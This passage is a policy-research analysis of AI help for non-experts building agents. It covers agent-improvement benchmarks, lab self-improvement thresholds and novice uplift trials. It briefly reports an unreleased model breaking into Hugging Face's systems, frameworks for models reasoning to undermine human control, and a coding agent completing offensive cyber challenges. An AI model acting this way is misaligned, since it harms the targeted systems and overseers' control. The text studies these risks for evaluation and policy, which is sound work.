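METR also wrote a family of tasks in which one agent improves another. The agent being tested runs a weaker agent, works out why it fails, changes it and tests the change, repeating if necessary. The weaker agent's job is simple, such as counting how many files in a folder are about machine learning. This makes it easier to see whether the tested agent can diagnose a fault, which is the part beginners find hardest. But an agent's success in repairing a file counter is weak evidence that it could improve an agent that does something difficult or dangerous.

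*Bounty*, METR's call for outsiders to contribute harder tasks, listed "Improve agent scaffolding" under post-training enhancement, which covers ways to get better performance from a model after its main training. It listed machine-learning research separately. The distinction is useful because a person can write a better scaffold without training a model or renting expensive hardware. Most later policies dropped this distinction and grouped all such work under AI research.

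Brown, Labib and colleagues, in *Auto-Enhance*, a 2024 workshop paper, tried to turn METR's idea into a broader test. A top-level agent receives a reference agent, a benchmark that the reference agent can attempt, and a goal. It can change the reference agent's prompts, tools or code, and it can rerun the benchmark to see what its changes did. Its score is based on the improvement:

improvement = score of the modified reference agent − score of the original

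If the reference agent were the meeting-room agent and the top-level agent raised its success rate from 70% to 78%, the improvement would be eight percentage points. METR had scored its tasks in a few discrete steps, which can't distinguish a small improvement from a slightly larger one. Auto-Enhance planned to use existing benchmarks in software repair, machine-learning experiments, computer security and hazardous knowledge, so that a gain would be meaningful outside the test.

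This way of scoring favors top-level agents that start with a bad reference agent. A scaffold with one obvious bug might improve by 40 points after a trivial repair, while a well-designed scaffold might improve by only two points after excellent work. Two top-level agents are therefore comparable only if they start with the same reference agent and have similar budgets.

An early trial by the team shows the promise of the test and the state of the technology in 2024. The top-level agent ran on GPT-4o in a ReAct loop. The reference agent, a small language model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had to decide whether the summary of a research paper was about the safety of highly advanced AI. Its accuracy was 0% and 24% with two simple prompts written by people, and 40% and 44% with two prompts written by the top-level agent.

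The team had to tell the top-level agent explicitly which function to modify and which script to run to test the new prompt. A non-expert would need to know both to give the same instructions, so the agent did only the work that remained after an expert had identified them.

The accuracies are also low for a question with two possible answers, since always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. The small model probably often gave replies that matched neither, and some of the improvement may have come from getting it to reply in the expected form. That is a real improvement, and beginners often need help with this, but it doesn't show that the top-level agent made the small model better at recognising safety research. The human prompts were also deliberately simple, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4o wrote better prompts than a careful person could.

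In their workshop paper, Brown and colleagues report a wider range of abilities. They write that top-level agents could repair non-trivial bugs in scaffolds and compare how well different models worked inside one. The agents could also make other systems more resistant to prompt injection, in which text from outside is meant to override an agent's instructions. They made progress on editing models too, for example to remove knowledge.

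Most of these changes would make an agent safer, but an agent that can repair a defensive scaffold can presumably repair a fraudulent one. This is a problem for any threshold based on such a test, because a high score would show that a model is useful for work on agents, which developers advertise as an advantage, but not that anyone would use it to cause harm.

### What replaced these tests

Newer benchmarks use the same basic arrangement but are more demanding. In one task from RSI-Bench's *Design an Agent Harness for Terminal Tasks*, an agent receives a fixed model, a working scaffold and a set of jobs to do through system commands. It may keep, rebuild or replace the scaffold. A separate program then runs the resulting scaffold on hidden jobs, and the score is the share completed. Across RSI-Bench, agents spend hours experimenting on visible data before one final run on a hidden test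 set, which guards against the overfitting that weakens many claims about automatic design.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tests whether general-purpose coding agents can develop and improve agent systems in several fields. The paper describes the test as the counterpart of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents give a model further training. A developer could use both to tell whether its coding agent is better at changing models or the software around them. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) cites two more benchmarks. HarnessDev tests whether language models can create and develop their own scaffolds, and Evo-Bench tests whether they can improve one. In 2024, only a few tasks and a plan existed for testing this kind of ability.

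*Hyperagents* (2026) introduces improvement@*k*, which measures how much a meta-agent improves other agents within a budget of *k*. The meta-agent stays fixed, so the measure separates skill at improving other agents from skill at improving oneself. One simple meta-agent, which had to produce better graders of olympiad-level maths, had an improvement@50 of 0.0 (confidence interval 0.0 to 0.13). Meta-agents from earlier runs of an older system also produced little or no improvement in agents in a new field. These results fit the mixed record of automatic design and suggest that a meta-agent that works on coding may not work on whatever task a beginner chooses.

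METR moved towards comparing AI agents directly with people in its research tests. It built seven machine-learning environments in which experts and AI agents start from the same solution, use the same hardware and can check their scores as they work. In one environment, the contestant has to design a scaffold that gets an old model to solve programming puzzles. Because the human contestants are experts, the results can show whether an agent works as well as a specialist, but not how much it would help a non-expert.

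All of these tests measure what the AI can do alone, a condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including in studies of uplift. A strong result tells us something about non-experts if the agent worked from a short request, because almost anyone who can install a coding agent could then use it to get a good scaffold. The result is much weaker evidence about non-experts when benchmark designers wrote the instructions. RSI-Bench gives the agent a measure of success, a set of rules, a research procedure and test data, which are the things a non-expert has most trouble supplying.

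The score could also underestimate what people can achieve. An office manager who watches the meeting-room agent for a week might notice a fault that the agent's own tests missed. Evaluators can also fail to bring out the full ability of both the meta-agent and the agent it builds. A score for an AI working alone therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a beginner could do with it.

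### From test scores to the pace of research

Developers now rely less on tests of this kind when they assess AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will strengthen its safeguards. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the revised policy puts less emphasis on whether a model passes a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models.

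Automated AI research still has a threshold. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that the model did not cross it. The company judged Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. This broadly fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model did nearly all the engineering for two research projects but produced papers that reviewers rejected.

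*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing with the US financial regulator on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

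The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy allows the threshold to be met in two ways. The first is for a model to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The second is for the pace of improvement in AI capabilities to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

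Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Suppose half of a year's progress comes from research and the other half from larger computers. If AI doubled researchers' output and nothing else changed, total progress would rise by 50%.

Anthropic and METR disagree about how close Anthropic had already come to the threshold. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted text, thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

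The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the baseline itself is an estimate. The November decision is harder to check because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen, and the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind. Basing a decision on forecasts still has an advantage, because the research behind a new model has already happened by the time a benchmark shows faster progress.

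This reveals little about agent building by outsiders. Work on scaffolds inside Anthropic may contribute to the measured acceleration, but the figure combines it with every other kind of research. The figure also excludes agents built outside the company, such as an office manager's first working agent.

Outside checks on OpenAI's assessments of AI research have been weaker. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. It argues that a company with a commercial interest in continuing shouldn't certify its own thresholds. This worry is reasonable, especially since much of the relevant evidence is about a company's internal work and outsiders can't collect it.

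In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. These evaluations could make OpenAI's safety claims more credible, but they aren't the same as an independent decision on whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

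### What the thresholds cover

The AI research thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all concern work at leading laboratories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader, but it doesn't treat ordinary agent building as a risk either.

| Document | AI research | Autonomous action by the model | A non-expert building an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | A large boost to OpenAI's own researchers, or fully automated research | A subject for research, without a threshold | Not covered |
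| Anthropic's policy of 2026 | Replacement of its research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | Part of its assessment of alignment risk | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind's framework of 2025 | Much faster AI progress, or automation of a research team | Levels for reasoning that could help a model escape control | Not covered |
| EU code of practice of 2025 | An ability that can contribute to serious risks | Loss of control is a named risk | Covered only through the harm that the agent could cause |

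*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that contains its current thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

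A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, either as an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by bringing about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The High threshold measures assistance, but only to people who are already among the most skilled in the world.

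In biology and chemistry, by contrast, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI has no equivalent threshold for helping novices build agents.

The required safeguards also differ. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model that reaches High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity needs protection against misuse before outside release. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs better security, mainly to prevent its theft. Even then, the framework wouldn't require OpenAI to limit how much the model helps people build agents.

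OpenAI's risk framework has no threshold for autonomous replication. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists it among the research categories, for which threat models or tests are not yet mature enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its model Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. The break-in and the evidence about Astra both concern what models do with tools, so a new version of the framework might address agents more directly.

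Anthropic's threshold leaves out non-experts for a similar reason. Both ways of meeting it compare AI with professional research or measure the progress that such research produces. The company says it worries that automated research could advance faster than humans can understand it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. A non-expert who connects a finished model to an office calendar doesn't raise these concerns.

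Anthropic does, however, restrict help with building cutting-edge AI. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes classifiers, programs that sort requests to Claude Fable 5 by subject, so that the system can refuse such requests or pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls these measures "frontier LLM development safeguards", which suggests that they are meant for people developing large language models, not people writing ordinary scaffolds.

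If such a classifier flagged a beginner's question about scaffolds, the effect would probably be small, since Opus 4.8 should be able to write a loop with two tools. The safeguard still matters as a precedent because it limits assistance according to what the user is trying to build. It is the current measure closest to the "assisting" part of Shevlane and colleagues' definition.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have two capability levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the first when its use substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework also includes levels for a model's ability to reason about its situation and undermine human control. These concern the model's own conduct, so they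 don't cover a person who asks for help building an agent.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists automated AI research, autonomous operation and tool use among the capabilities that can contribute to such risks. Companies define their own risk levels, so the code sets no threshold comparable to a doubled pace of progress.

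The code comes closest to covering non-experts in its descriptions of chemical, biological and cyber risks, which include lowering the barriers for malicious actors. An assistant's help to a beginner building an agent would fall within the cyber risk if the agent could carry out serious cyberattacks, but not if the agent were harmless.

Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports on an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI presents perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A better scaffold can make an agent far more capable without changing the model or its perplexity. Thresholds based mainly on perplexity would therefore miss this gain, as do thresholds based on the computation used in training.

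### The case for leaving it without a threshold

The simplest reason not to set a threshold for help with agent building is that building agents is ordinary. Companies sell tools and publish guides for it, and most of the resulting agents do harmless work. If helping a non-expert build a working agent were enough to cross the threshold, current models would probably have crossed it already. Developers would then have to restrict a very common use of their products or ignore their own policy.

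C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder. Help with agent building clearly meets the first, since people already get such help. Whether the harm is severe or hard to reverse depends on what the agent does. It is debatable whether the risk is new, because the web already offers sample code, and nobody has measured the uplift well.

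OpenAI set a precedent for leaving out a capability that many people consider dangerous when it removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, arguing that the need for a society-wide response didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk. The same disagreement would arise over agent building, where the harm is also spread across many uses.

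A better argument is that evaluators can catch the harm in the domain where the agent is used. An agent that attacks computer networks is dangerous because of what it can do to them, whoever designed its scaffold. For example, OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra rests on a description that already assumes a scaffold. *Path to Astra* places the model at the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

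Safeguards can follow the same division. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the general version of the model has extra protections that stop it from performing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If these protections work, they apply whether someone calls the model from a home-made agent or types a question. The provider can then allow nearly all agent building and still refuse the dangerous steps.

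### The case against

This arrangement depends on the same company seeing both the design and the harmful use. But a user can get a general scaffold from one company's assistant and add the harmful purpose later, when running it on an open-weight model. The developer of that model may have tested it for dangerous abilities, but perhaps only with a much weaker scaffold.

Auto-Enhance raises a related concern about scaffold improvements, which need far less computing power than training a new model and so are easy to copy, difficult to regulate and likely to spread quickly. A new design could suddenly make models that anyone can already download much more capable, and their developers couldn't take them back. If the improvement is found before a model's release, developers and regulators can at least take it into account. This supports testing models with the best scaffolds that AI systems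 can design, though it concerns powerful new designs more than beginners' ability to assemble existing ones.

Tests in a particular field can also miss a change in the number of people able to cause harm. Suppose 1,000 people would like to run a certain kind of fraud with an agent, and 20 of them could build it without an assistant. If an assistant raises that number to 200, there could be ten times as many fraudulent agents, but a test of the best possible agent would show no difference because the best one is no more capable than before. OpenAI's threshold for biology addresses this problem because it covers what novices can do, but the thresholds for AI research don't.

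Frauds of this kind might never count as severe under a framework written for catastrophes. It seems right to leave most harmful agents to ordinary law and spam filters, which already deal with other tools that criminals use. That approach is less convincing for agents that could do great damage in fields such as cybersecurity, where the number of capable attackers matters as much as the skill of the best one.

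Help with agent building is worth tracking even without a good measure. OpenAI already has research categories for risks that nobody can yet measure well, and developers could track help with agent building in the same way, without restricting anything when the figure rises. Teams that test for biological and cyber risks could use the results to decide which agents a person with little skill could realistically use in the tasks they test.

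A separate threshold for help with agent building doesn't seem justified while most of the agents that beginners can build are harmless and the dangerous ones fall within fields that already have thresholds. But this argument holds only if evaluators test those fields with agents that an assistant helped to build or built outright. If they use only a simple scaffold of their own, they can't assume that their tests cover this kind of help.

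## What would trials with non-experts show that tests of the model cannot?

Trials with non-experts would show how much of a model's ability a person can use when they may not know what to ask or how to check the answer. Tests of the model alone cannot show this because they leave that person out. Researchers have measured the difference between what a model can do and what non-experts can do with it most carefully in biology, and more recently in cybersecurity, and some results surprised experts. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for agent building, but a harmless one would be fairly easy to design.

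### Why a model's score doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a coding agent that receives a good description of the meeting-room task builds a working agent in 80 of 100 attempts. An office worker using the same coding agent might succeed less often, because they leave out a rule or accept a program that doesn't work, or more often, because they notice a wrong booking and ask for a repair. Uplift also depends on how often the office worker would succeed with only the web, which no test of the model can measure.

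Vaccaro and colleagues propose a synergy ratio alongside their uplift ratio. It divides what the person and the AI achieve together by what the better of the two achieves alone:

synergy = person with AI / max(person alone, AI alone)

If office workers succeed 20% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a coding agent that succeeds 80% of the time by itself, their uplift ratio is 2.5 (50/20) but their synergy is only 0.63 (50/80). The agent helps them a lot, but they still succeed more than a third less often with it than it does alone.

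In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who later helped run a laboratory trial, writes in a METR post (2026) that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five standard laboratory tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that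 included irrelevant ones. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers can't explain the results.

The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks, which model part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it doesn't show that AI was useless.

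Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the task of growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it uses much more of the data.

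Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the control group but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

### Questions answered at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, found a much larger effect on work that people can do on a computer. In the study, 57 people with little experience of complex biological experiments attempted questions and coding tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as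 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. Yet the models often did better without the novices:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
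| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

On the first test, the novices' synergy was only about 0.5. This shortfall is partly because a novice can't know beforehand which of several models will score best. It also seems to be partly because people overruled good answers. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better.

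The novices' advantage in the last row may come partly from leaked questions, rather than entirely from what people added themselves. Some participants found the questions from that test posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

The participants weren't all typical beginners. The 47 who attempted the long coding tasks had science or engineering backgrounds and knew Python, and some in both groups had experience testing language models. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, so their results depend on a small number of people.

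### Why the two studies point in different directions

The simplest explanation is that copying a model's correct answer is enough to get full marks on a question, but following its instructions in a laboratory also takes practical skill. Someone with correct instructions for handling cells still has to recognise healthy ones and keep the equipment sterile, which a video may teach better than text. This would explain both the small effect in the laboratory and the popularity of YouTube.

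Manual skill can't fully explain the results, though. AI helped most with growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. It helped less with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials. In the laboratory, too, part of the problem was that novices couldn't judge the advice. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices didn't know enough to notice.

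The main measures also differ. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, whereas the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three core tasks. When almost nobody completes all three, a modest benefit at every step can go undetected. Chance may explain some of the remaining gap, since the laboratory result is consistent with a gain of up to 2.6-fold and the computer study with one as low as about 2.4-fold.

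The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This agrees with Zhang and colleagues and fits the same division between planning and doing, because writing a protocol is computer work.

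The institute also reports that, in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use and success in growing cells. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because persistent people probably ask more questions and would also do better without AI.

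A much smaller trial shows how easily such studies can mislead. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Two fewer successes in the ChatGPT group would have removed the difference, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. The study's observations are more useful than its success rates. For example, an earlier version of the AI repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

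### Human participants and simulated ones

Cybersecurity is closer to agent building than laboratory work is, because a computer can carry out the advice. An early test, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), compared people's attempts at a four-phase attack on a practice system with and without a model. Inexperienced participants completed a total of 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, a 22% gain that was not statistically significant. None finished all four phases within an hour. Skilled participants completed slightly fewer phases with the model.

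Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied low-skilled attackers in two ways. They first built a benchmark of eight tasks, divided each task into harmless-looking steps, and sent the steps to ten models, with no human novices involved. Most models wrote functionally complete code and rarely refused. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) than those with only the internet. A second, task-by-task analysis also found an advantage for AI-written code, but it was not statistically significant.

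The human study supports the claim that novices now get further in these attacks, but not that they can finish them, which readers could easily infer from the benchmark. The benchmark gave the models steps that experts had checked, and much of what a novice can't do may be dividing a task correctly. Che and colleagues report that weaker participants gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that gain could be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever help they receive.

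The largest cyber trial, by RAND for the UK institute, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants three chains of practice attacks and assigned half of them to use AI. AI raised the share who completed the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

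AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and enough motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code instead of novices, with simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, including the ones that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers had to step in only when a process hung.

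This is strong evidence about what a coding agent can do on a well-defined challenge, but weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers could recognise a hung process and knew the challenges had solutions. RAND notes that some people would find installing Claude Code daunting, though a chatbot can help with that.

| Study | Human novices | What stood in for a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 | – |
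| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | – |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | 10 | – |
| UK AISI, writing protocols | Yes, number not stated | – |
| UK AISI, troubleshooting from images | None | Questions and photographs that mimic a novice's |
| Che and colleagues, benchmark | None | Ready-made steps that experts had checked |
| Che and colleagues, human study | 38 | – |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyber trial | Some of the 157 participants | – |
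| Sperisen and colleagues, repeat with Claude Code | None | Researchers using simple instructions |

A trial with non-experts tests the assumptions that all three simulations make about how a novice behaves, such as that the novice will take a useful photograph or ask for the right step.

### What carries over to agent building

Building an agent doesn't require the manual skill that laboratory work does, and feedback comes much faster. Participants in the laboratory trial waited up to a day to learn whether they had assembled DNA correctly, whereas someone building a meeting-room agent can run it and see an error within seconds. If they use a coding agent, they don't have to pass the error message back to the AI themselves. The computer studies are therefore probably a better guide to agent building than the laboratory trial, and RAND's repeat with Claude Code may be the best guide.

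The builder still has to specify the goal and judge the result. RAND's challenges made both easy, because each had one hidden piece of text to find, and finding it proved success. In an office, there is no such text to confirm that the agent works. If the manager forgets to mention that one colleague needs step-free access, the coding agent may build exactly what the manager asked for, and the result may pass every test the coding agent writes without accounting for that need.

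Deferring to the AI raised scores, but on questions that the AI usually got right and the novice didn't. A builder who accepts everything will do well on the code and badly on the parts only they know about, such as who needs which room, so builders need to know which parts to check. Zhang and colleagues found that AI improved people's sense of when they were right, but that sense was still unreliable. Those who reported complete confidence were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

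A trial of agent building should therefore measure both whether people end up with a program that runs and whether they notice when it does the wrong thing.

### A trial with three arms

The trial could use the meeting-room agent, which is harmless and has results that a program can check. Participants would be adult non-experts, and each would have two working days. A computer would randomly assign them to one of three arms.

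| Arm | What participants may use |
|---|---|
| Internet only | Search engines, tutorials, sample code and no-code tools without AI builders |
| Explaining assistant | The same, plus a chat model that answers in prose and can't supply code |
| Coding agent | The same, plus an agent that writes, runs and corrects code |

Each participant's finished agent would run on the same model with the same spending limit. The organisers would set up the accounts and a dummy calendar beforehand. Doing so would remove an obstacle that beginners face in real life, but it would keep a billing problem from determining the result.

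Participants would receive a short note from an imaginary office manager and 30 past emails instead of a finished specification. Some rules would appear only in the emails. One sender might always need step-free access, and another might write dates with the month first. Participants would have to find these rules and decide how to test for them. In most benchmarks, that work is already done for the AI.

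A program would then run each agent on 100 held-out requests three times. The tests would include rooms that someone else takes at the last moment, a calendar that responds slowly, and requests too vague to fulfil without asking a question. An agent would pass if it handled at least 90 requests correctly in every run and never held two rooms for one meeting. The trial would also record the share of requests each agent handled correctly, because pass-or-fail results would not show who came close.

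To keep the scoring blind, each agent would be identified only by a number. Two graders who didn't know which arm of the trial it came from would judge the cases that a program can't, such as whether a clarifying question was reasonable. They would see the agent's emails and bookings but not its code, because the code's style could reveal whether an AI wrote it. As a similar precaution, Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

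Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In this trial, everyone could also receive the same agent with three planted faults and try to find them. One fault would produce an error message, and the other two would silently produce wrong bookings. Before seeing their results, participants would also predict how many of the 100 requests their own agent would get right. Someone who predicts 95 when their agent gets only 60 right would put a bad agent to work without knowing it.

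The coding agent should also attempt the task many times on its own, first from the manager's note and emails and then from a complete specification. If it does well only with the complete specification, the difficulty lies in stating the goal. If people in the coding-agent arm do better than the agent does alone with the same note and emails, the people have contributed something. These solo runs cost little because they need no participants.

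*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that rewards can dramatically affect performance and that participants who know each other may share information. The trial should therefore pay a bonus for the held-out score and seat the arms in separate rooms. It would also have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says the field has virtually no established standards, so the organisers should publish the pass mark, the definition of a non-expert and the planned analysis before anyone starts.

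A trial that uses a harmless task would trigger almost no refusals, so it would probably overstate how much help someone with an openly harmful goal would get. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a harmless task predict results on similar tasks before using them to judge a dangerous one. Researchers could start by adding a second task, such as designing an agent that sorts invoices.

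### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on the success rates the trial has to tell apart. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true success rates in two arms and *m* their average. A common formula for the number of people per arm is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of two equally good arms would show a false difference about one time in 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%.

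Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet and 50% with a coding agent. Then *m* is 0.35, the first term in the brackets is 1.32 and the second is 0.54. The square of their sum is 3.46, and dividing by 0.3², or 0.09, gives 38.5, so the trial needs 39 people per arm. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need 435 per arm. Such a rise would double the success rate, but it is only five percentage points, which a few lucky people could produce in a smaller trial.

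| True success rates | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 39 | 63 |
| 35% and 50% | 170 | 280 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 321 | 530 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 719 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. 80% power seems enough for a study involving a room-booking agent.

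The second row matters for a trial with three arms. If the explaining assistant raised success to 35% and the coding agent to 50%, a trial with 39 people per arm would probably show that the coding agent outperforms the internet, but not that it outperforms the assistant. A stricter significance level, to allow for all three comparisons, would raise the first figure from 39 to 52. About 16% of participants in the laboratory trial left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, the organisers would have to recruit 47 people per arm to finish with 39.

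The third row uses the internet group's success rate in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues would have needed about four times as many people as they had to detect a doubling of that rate. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and even the more cautious forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

The organisers of an agent-building trial could avoid the same mistake by first giving the task to about 30 people with only the internet. If six succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 10% and 37%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out a task that almost nobody can do. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer a task that nearly everyone fails without AI, because it leaves the most room for improvement. That works well if the AI's effect is large, but if the effect is modest, both groups fail and the trial shows very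 little, as happened with RAND's harder attack chains.

If the trial found no significant difference, that wouldn't show that AI gives no help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. With 39 people per arm, the data usually wouldn't rule out a gain of 10 or 15 points.

### How quickly new models date the result

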